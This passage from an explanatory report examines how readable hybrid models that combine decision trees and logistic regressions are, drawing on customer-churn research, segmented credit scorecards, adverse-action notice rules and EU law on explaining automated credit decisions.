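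In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates closer to the inflated price. Their estimates averaged $1.48 million with two variables and $1.38 million with eight, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million for people who did not see them. In the second experiment, seeing the coefficients again made people less likely to correct the mistake.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, did not. In it, people estimated each price before they saw the model, which may have made them look more carefully at each apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartments' odd features in the earlier experiments.

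The researchers tested the distraction explanation on another 800 people by showing half of them a message that the apartment was unusual. Without the message, the average estimate was $1.43 million with visible coefficients and $1.32 million with hidden ones. With the message, it was $1.27 million in both groups. These results fit the explanation, although the researchers didn't record what people were looking at or thinking about.

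Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent such an apartment because they had read the coefficients and seen that the model overvalued bathrooms. Visible coefficients thus helped experts looking for weaknesses in the model, but hindered members of the public judging one apartment at a time. An analyst could examine the churn hybrid in the same way and find its suspicious fall in risk when a frequent caller passes 246.6 daytime minutes. An employee who handles one customer after another might do better if the coefficients were hidden until needed and unusual records carried a warning.

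### Counting the steps for one customer

Slack and colleagues proposed predicting difficulty from the number of operations a computer performs to produce the output. In a tree, each test takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the case has reached a leaf and making the comparison. Arriving at the leaf takes two more, so a case that goes through d tests needs 3d + 2 operations. The four-leaf churn tree requires at most three tests, and therefore at most 11 operations.

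The hybrid requires the same comparisons to find the leaf, and then 15 products, a sum and a conversion to a probability. A customer in leaf 7 has 15 products, an intercept and a leaf coefficient, which take 16 additions. The conversion takes four operations (changing the sign, raising e to a power, adding 1 and dividing), and comparing the result with the cut-off takes one. The total is

11 + 15 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 47

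or more than four times as many as for the tree. Slack and colleagues traced the operations of actual programs, so their own count for the hybrid might be somewhat different.

A reader who understands the model can skip much of this. Ten of the 15 variables are yes/no, and eight of those are states, of which a customer can live in only one. Only the other five variables need real multiplication. For the customer with 200 daytime minutes and no plans, the sum comes down to seven numbers:

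−3.786 + 1.000 + 1.400 + 1.200 − 0.292 + 1.251 − 2.664 = −1.891

If the cut-off is 0.5, the minus sign already shows that the model predicts the customer will stay. The reader then needs only three comparisons, five multiplications and six additions. A worksheet like the one in the experiment would hide the shortcut, because it has a line for every variable, including those that contribute nothing.

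Even with the shortcut, the hybrid requires as many multiplications as the largest logistic regression Slack and colleagues tested, and the reader must also find the right leaf. In their experiment, people took longer as the number of operations rose. But accuracy clearly fell only for trees, and the logistic regressions covered too narrow a range to show a trend. Slack and colleagues also mention six experiments by Lage and colleagues with 900 people, in which more complex sets of rules slowed people down without significantly increasing their errors.

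It is therefore fairly safe to expect people to take longer to score a customer with the hybrid than with its tree, and they would likely make more mistakes. The size of the increase is unknown. Multiplying the 77 percent for trees by the 64 percent for logistic regressions would give 49 percent, but this assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the other. In the experiment, 425 people got both logistic regression questions right, whereas about 369 would have if the two answers had been independent. A wrong calculation can also lead to the right yes-or-no answer.

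The number of steps also matters less in practice, because a company would score its customers by computer. The reader still has to understand what the score depends on, and the number of steps is a poor measure of how hard that is. For example, finding the effect of the international plan takes only three coefficients, but the reader has to know that all three are involved.

### How to test a combined model

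An experiment on the hybrid should focus on changes that move a customer to another leaf. Each participant would work with one of five models of the churn data: the four-leaf tree, a plain logistic regression, the hybrid with its tree and published coefficients, the same hybrid plus a table of effects for each leaf, or a logistic model tree.

Each participant would answer questions about changes that leave the customer in the same leaf of the hybrid, such as taking the voice mail plan, and changes that can move the customer to another leaf, such as taking the international plan. The customer with 200 daytime minutes is a good test case because a reader who relies on the plan's published odds ratio would wrongly answer that this customer will probably stay.

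In the plain regression, both kinds of question require the same calculation. If leaf indicators mislead readers, those given the published coefficients should be less accurate on changes that move a customer to another leaf, and the drop should be larger than in the plain regression. The table of effects should remove most of this difference. If it doesn't, readers are probably having trouble converting odds to probabilities. If accuracy doesn't drop with the published coefficients, readers handle the leaves better than we would expect from the algebra.

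The experiment would need about 380 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 62 to 52 percent correct, if each person answered one such question. Asking each person several questions would reduce this number. The sample should include retention staff as well as analysts, given how much experience mattered in Piltaver and colleagues' harder tasks. Half the participants should also have a program that calculates the probability for any values they enter. The experimenters could then record whether these participants run it again with the new value or rely on the odds ratio.

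A separate task would test whether people notice mistakes. One customer's record could show 2,000 daytime minutes but a daytime charge for only 200. The tree would give this customer a probability of 0.718, which looks normal, while the hybrid would give one above 0.999. That extreme figure alone might alert people, so some participants should see only the prediction and the record. Comparing them with people who also see the coefficients would show whether the coefficients help or distract.

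*Editable Machine Learning Models?* argues that such studies should let people edit the model in an adapted version of a real machine learning interface, rather than rely on questionnaires. For the hybrid, analysts could try to remove the fall in risk for frequent callers who pass 246.6 minutes. Lowering the coefficient of leaf 5 would shrink the fall but also weaken the effect of a fourth service call for everyone below that threshold. It is better to split the heavy users by service calls. An analyst who suggests this has understood how the tree and the regression work together.

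## Use in customer retention and credit decisions

Companies trying to keep customers and lenders deciding on credit both have reasons to use models that people can read. In customer retention, most of the evidence comes from researchers who fitted combined models to company data and judged the readability themselves. Lenders already use such models on a large scale, and the law requires them to explain refusals.

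### The logit leaf model

De Caigny, Coussement and De Bock introduced the logit leaf model in 2018, in *A new hybrid classification algorithm for customer churn prediction*. A decision tree divides the customers into segments, and a separate logistic regression then predicts churn in each one. *Less is more* (Hendriks, 2022) describes how C4.5 grows the tree and how each regression adds variables one at a time, using the Akaike information criterion to decide which to include. Cross-validation sets the amount of pruning and the minimum leaf size.

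Unlike LMT, the logit leaf model fits each leaf's regression from scratch. Steinberg and Cardell had tried this in CART trees without success. Each leaf's coefficients are easier to interpret than LMT's because they describe only the customers in that leaf, but a small leaf provides little data for fitting a regression. Choosing the minimum leaf size by cross-validation probably helps, since it can rule out leaves that are too small to predict well.

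De Caigny and colleagues compared the models on 14 datasets using two measures of how well they rank customers by churn risk. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen churner a higher risk than a randomly chosen stayer. Top-decile lift is the churn rate among the tenth of customers ranked riskiest, divided by the churn rate among all customers. The logit leaf model did significantly better than decision trees and logistic regression, and at least as well as random forests and LMT. This is better evidence for combining the two methods than the original tests of LMT, in which LMT rarely beat both a tree and a regression.

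The evidence on comprehensibility is much weaker. It consists of a case study in which the researchers observed "some key benefits" over decision trees and logistic regression. A case study can show what information a model provides, but not whether a retention manager would interpret it correctly.

Later studies have mostly repeated this pattern. Coussement, Phan and colleagues used the model to predict which students would drop out of online courses. In *Uplift modeling and its implications for B2B customer churn prediction*, de Caigny, Coussement and colleagues adapted it to estimate how much a retention offer would change a customer's behaviour. This estimate is more useful to a company than the risk of churn, because some high-risk customers will leave regardless of the offer. On data from 6,432 customers of a European software provider, their version beat three other models of this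 kind. They again used a case study to show that the output was accessible.

Hendriks used 80,000 policies from a Dutch insurer to try to improve the regressions by penalising large coefficients, and by growing the tree on one part of the data and estimating the coefficients on another. Łapczyński's hybrid had used the same customers for both steps. Hendriks found that splitting the data improved the predictions, even though each step had fewer cases. However, a penalised regression without a tree ranked customers about as well, though its probabilities were less accurate than the tree version's.

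One of Hendriks's other changes makes the model harder to read. The insurer's data had 90 postcode areas, too many for separate coefficients in every leaf, so Hendriks replaced each area with the averages of other variables among its policies. A coefficient might then apply to the average age of an area's policyholders, and a manager could easily mistake it for the effect of the customer's own age.

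### Different reasons for leaving in different segments

CHAID is a tree-growing algorithm that chooses splits with chi-squared tests and can divide a group into more than two branches. Marketing analysts have combined it with logistic regression in different ways. *An Automatic Interaction Detection Hybrid Model for Bankcard Response Classification* (2019) uses CHAID to find interaction terms for a single regression, much like the hybrid CART-Logit model. *Applying CHAID for logistic regression diagnostics and classification accuracy improvement* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2009) uses it to find the customers for whom a regression predicts badly.

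They first fitted one logistic regression to 2,000 telephone customers and recorded whether it classified each one correctly. CHAID then looked for groups with different rates of correct answers. The regression was right for only 64.2 percent of customers with an international plan, but for 95.8 percent of those without the plan who used between 180.6 and 226.1 daytime minutes. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya then fitted a separate regression to each of four segments. These are some of the coefficients, with a dash where the selection procedure dropped the variable:

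| Segment | Evening minutes | Service calls | International minutes | Daytime minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International plan | 0.004 | 0.167 | 0.343 | – |
| No plan, up to 180.6 daytime minutes | −0.005 | 1.174 | – | – |
| No plan, 180.6 to 226.1 minutes | 0.006 | 0.271 | – | 0.029 |
| No plan, over 226.1 minutes | 0.052 | – | 0.165 | 0.101 |

Each service call multiplies the odds of churn by 3.2 among light users without the plan, but service calls dropped out of the regression for heavy users. This fits the fall in risk that Łapczyński's hybrid predicted for frequent callers who pass 246.6 daytime minutes.

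The two studies probably used overlapping data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The variables match, and both plain regressions have a coefficient of 0.511 for service calls. The heavy users' coefficients are also very large. In that segment, 100 more evening minutes multiply the odds of churn by about 180, which would fit the suspicion that somebody generated the records from rules.

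On 1,333 test customers, the separate regressions were 92.1 percent accurate, compared with 85.0 percent for the single regression. The single regression was no more accurate than predicting that everyone would stay, since 1,133 of the customers did. The separate regressions identified 120 of the 200 churners, while the single regression identified 32. The AUC was 0.890 for the separate regressions, 0.812 for the single regression and 0.835 for CART, although Antipov and Pokryshevskaya required each leaf of the CART tree to contain at least 100 customers.

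Their reading of one coefficient shows how easily people can misinterpret a coefficient even when each segment has its own equation. The voice mail plan has a coefficient of −15.162 among heavy users, and they suggest that these customers "may be extremely unsatisfied" with it. This makes sense only if the variable equals 1 for customers *without* the plan. Their first regression seems to use this coding, because its signs for both plans are the reverse of Łapczyński's. But if the segment regressions use the ordinary coding, the plan makes heavy users much less likely to leave. Łapczyński's odds ratio of 0.33 for the plan supports this second reading. A company that acted on the first reading might withdraw a service that was keeping its customers.

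Some researchers have since given up readable equations in the segments. In *Hybrid black-box classification for customer churn prediction with segmented interpretability analysis*, De Caigny, de Bock and Verboven (2024) replace the equations with more powerful models that capture curved effects, then explain those models with an extension of SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. They tested the predictions on 14 churn datasets and illustrated the explanations with a case study. A manager can still read the rules that define each segment, but has no formula to check inside it. In *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring*, De Lange, Bogaert and colleagues repeat the criticism that such explanations are not perfectly faithful to the model. De Bock co-wrote both papers, so even researchers who develop these models don't follow a single approach.

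### Segmented scorecards

Lenders have long used a similar design. A scorecard is a table that gives an applicant points for each characteristic, such as the number of recent credit applications. The points add up to a score, which lenders usually treat as the rescaled log-odds of repayment. In a segmented system, a tree first assigns each applicant to a group, and each group has its own scorecard. If the scorecards are logistic regressions, the system is a logistic model tree.

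Credit history models typically use several scorecards, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). FICO Score 9 has 13, and a typical scorecard has 12 to 20 variables, according to FICO's 2018 white paper *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers*. FICO dominated the American market in 2010, when its models produced over 90 percent of the scores sold to firms for credit decisions, according to an estimate cited in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Analysis of Differences between Consumer- and Creditor-Purchased Credit Scores* (2012). FICO's competitor VantageScore reports that 42 billion of its scores were used in 2024.

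The Federal Reserve built a small version to study how credit scores work, using the records of 200,437 people:

| Scorecard | Share of people | Characteristics | Serious payment problems within 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most two accounts | 9.9% | 8 | 34.8% |
| Three or more accounts, no major blemish | 58.9% | 8 | 7.4% |
| Three or more accounts, with a major blemish | 31.2% | 10 | 64.7% |

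One study fitted its scoring points by least squares to reduce computation, whereas the industry typically uses logistic regression. An algorithm divided each variable into ranges by repeatedly searching for the best cut, in effect growing a small tree for each one. It allowed a cut only if the risk kept rising or kept falling from each range to the next.

Anyone with a credit report could work out which of these three groups a person belongs to. That is harder with VantageScore 4.0, which has seven scorecards. According to its overview, VantageScore (2017), the first groups depend on simple facts, such as whether a file has any recent activity. But further scores divide people with three or more accounts into four groups. The first split is at 600 on one score, and the next is at 545 or 670 on another, depending on the branch. To explain why someone is in one of these four groups, an analyst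 would first have to explain two other models.

It isn't clear that segmentation makes credit scores more accurate. Bijak and Thomas, in *Does segmentation always improve model performance in credit scoring?*, tested this on datasets of 7,835 to 186,574 customers from two British banks and a European credit bureau. They used CART, CHAID and LOTUS to split customers into groups and fitted a logistic regression to each group. None of these models did considerably better than a single scorecard. On the smallest dataset, the single scorecard beat the CART and CHAID versions by three to five points on a 100-point scale.

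Idbenjra, Coussement and de Caigny (2024), in *Investigating the beneficial impact of segmentation-based modelling for credit scoring*, are more positive. Using data on 65,536 customers, they found that the logit leaf model was a viable alternative to trees and logistic regression and was very competitive with more complex methods. The difference may come from the data or from how the researchers prepared the variables. Bijak and Thomas divided every numerical variable into ranges before fitting the scorecards, so even their single scorecard could represent curved effects, which would have left less for a tree to add.

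Bijak and Thomas also found that the tree can account for much of the separation between good and bad customers, which leaves less for the scorecards to separate. The Federal Reserve's model shows the same pattern. Its KS statistic, which measures how well a score separates the two, is 73.0 for the whole system but only 53.4 within the group without major blemishes. A person's group is therefore an important part of the score, although no scorecard lists it.

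### Moving to another scorecard

A change in a person's record may move them to another group, which can change the points for all their other characteristics. A late payment can therefore affect the score both through its own row in the table and by moving the person to a group with a different table.

The removal of late payments from credit reports probably causes many such moves. FICO studied Americans who had been at least 90 days late on a payment in 2009 or 2010. About six million of them had such a record removed between May and July 2016, and their average score rose by 14 points. For those who had no other serious late payments left, it rose by 33 points. The average didn't change for people who had nothing removed.

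Removing the last serious blemish from a credit record would move many people to another group in the Federal Reserve's model, and FICO Score 9 also has a separate scorecard for people with past major blemishes. But the published averages don't separate the effect of changing scorecards from the effect of removing the record. Of the people who had a record removed, 29 percent saw no increase in their score. FICO suggests that some had new late payments or higher card balances. Moving to a less favourable scorecard could be another cause, and checking this would require scoring each person's old and new records with both scorecards.

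### Calculating the reasons for a refusal

In a hypothetical example, a lender requires loan applicants to score at least 245 points, using a points table for five characteristics with values from an illustrative scorecard in FICO's white paper. The lender has also added a leaf indicator from a decision tree, as in the hybrid CART-Logit model. This indicator subtracts 40 points from applicants who both have a credit file less than 36 months old and have applied for credit at least twice in the last six months.

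The applicant gets 260 points from the table but loses 40 because of the leaf, so the lender refuses the loan at 220 points. To find the main reasons, it can compare the applicant's points in each row with the average for other people. The averages below are invented:

| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
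| Last serious late payment 26 months ago | 55 | 50 | −5 | 62 | 7 |
| 30% of credit limits in use | 45 | 50 | 5 | 48 | 3 |
| Credit file 30 months old | 60 | 62 | 2 | 68 | 8 |
| Two recent credit applications | 45 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 10 |
| Two bank cards | 55 | 50 | −5 | 50 | −5 |
| Leaf: short file and recent applications | −40 | −10 | 30 | −5 | 35 |
| Total | 220 | 247 | 27 | 278 | 58 |

The leaf is the main reason in both comparisons, but it doesn't correspond to a single variable. If the lender left it out and compared the applicant with people just above the cut-off, the notice would list the use of credit limits first. This would be bad advice, because even the maximum of 65 points for using little of the available credit would raise the total only to 240, and the lender would still refuse the loan.

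Either of two other changes would be enough. With one recent credit application instead of two, the applicant would gain 15 points in the table and leave the leaf, for a total of 275. With a file six months older, the applicant would gain no points in the table but would still leave the leaf, for a total of 260. The lender should therefore name both the short file and the recent applications. Shapley values would lead to the same conclusion because, compared with someone who meets neither condition, each condition accounts for 20 of the 40 points.

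For people whose files had been inactive for six months, VantageScore used machine learning to build characteristics that combine several facts, and assigned a reason code to each characteristic. Lenders can then produce notices automatically, but a notice helps the applicant only if the code describes the whole combination in words the applicant can understand.

With separate scorecards, the group's effect is even easier to miss, because there is no row for the leaf. In the Federal Reserve's model, almost two-thirds of people with a major blemish had serious payment problems. An applicant in that group could have average points in every row and still be refused, and comparing them only with others in the group would show no shortfall. To show how much the group matters, the lender would have to rescore the applicant on the other scorecard, as if the blemish were gone.

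### What lenders must explain

In the United States, under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official interpretation accepts both comparisons in the table above, and other methods that produce substantially similar results. It advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

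These rules fit a points table well. They are harder to apply to a leaf because a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. For the invented applicant, naming both the length of the credit file and the number of recent applications would probably meet this requirement. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so an accurate notice could omit that the two facts lost them 40 points only in combination, and that changing either one would have avoided the loss.

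A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in this case (C-203/22) that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy this right. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

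A lender therefore can't meet this duty just by handing over a tree and its coefficients, however readable an analyst finds them. The court suggested it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Combined models suit this because a computer can quickly find the smallest change that reverses a decision. For the invented applicant, the explanation could be "With one recent credit application instead of two, you would have had 275 points and passed."

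The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive adds a similar right for loans. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review by a person. Member states must apply their national versions from 20 November 2026.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It requires technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight for these systems, and gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. The version adopted in 2024 set these rules to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Commission guidelines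 from February 2025 leave some doubt about whether a plain logistic regression counts as an AI system, but rights under data protection law don't depend on whether it does.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor with the tree and the points tables can check many things without any data. They can find a person's group if the splits use ordinary variables, add up the points, and see whether the model uses a forbidden characteristic such as sex. They can also look for points that move in an unexpected direction, which a lender should be able to explain. In FICO's illustrative table, a person with three bank cards gets 60 points, but one with four or more gets only 50.

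Checking each table separately doesn't show whether the whole system behaves sensibly. Paying off a debt might earn points in every table but also move a person to a group where their other characteristics earn fewer. An auditor has to test for this by scoring the same people before and after the change. When FICO simulated paying down credit card debt, its own score fell for none of the records, whereas the score from a model made of thousands of trees fell for 9.2 percent of them. FICO was defending its own product, but others with access to the models could repeat the test.

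The auditor also needs repayment data to check that a score corresponds to the same risk of default in every group. If 600 points correspond to a 5 percent risk on one scorecard and 10 percent on another, a single cut-off treats people unequally. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* recommends testing both the whole system and each group's model, and realigning or rebuilding the model if the relationship between score and repayment differs. Bijak and Thomas point out that each extra scorecard adds to the cost of validation and monitoring, which is hard to justify if the scorecard doesn't improve the predictions.

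Discrimination is the hardest thing to check from the model alone. Race is absent from the tables, but the score may still affect racial groups unequally because other characteristics may be related to race. To study this, the Federal Reserve had to match its sample of 301,536 credit records with data from the Social Security Administration and a demographic information company. It could not match about a fifth of the people to Social Security records, and for many of the others it had to estimate race or ethnicity with another statistical model, because Social Security application forms before 1981 offered only "white", "black" and "other".
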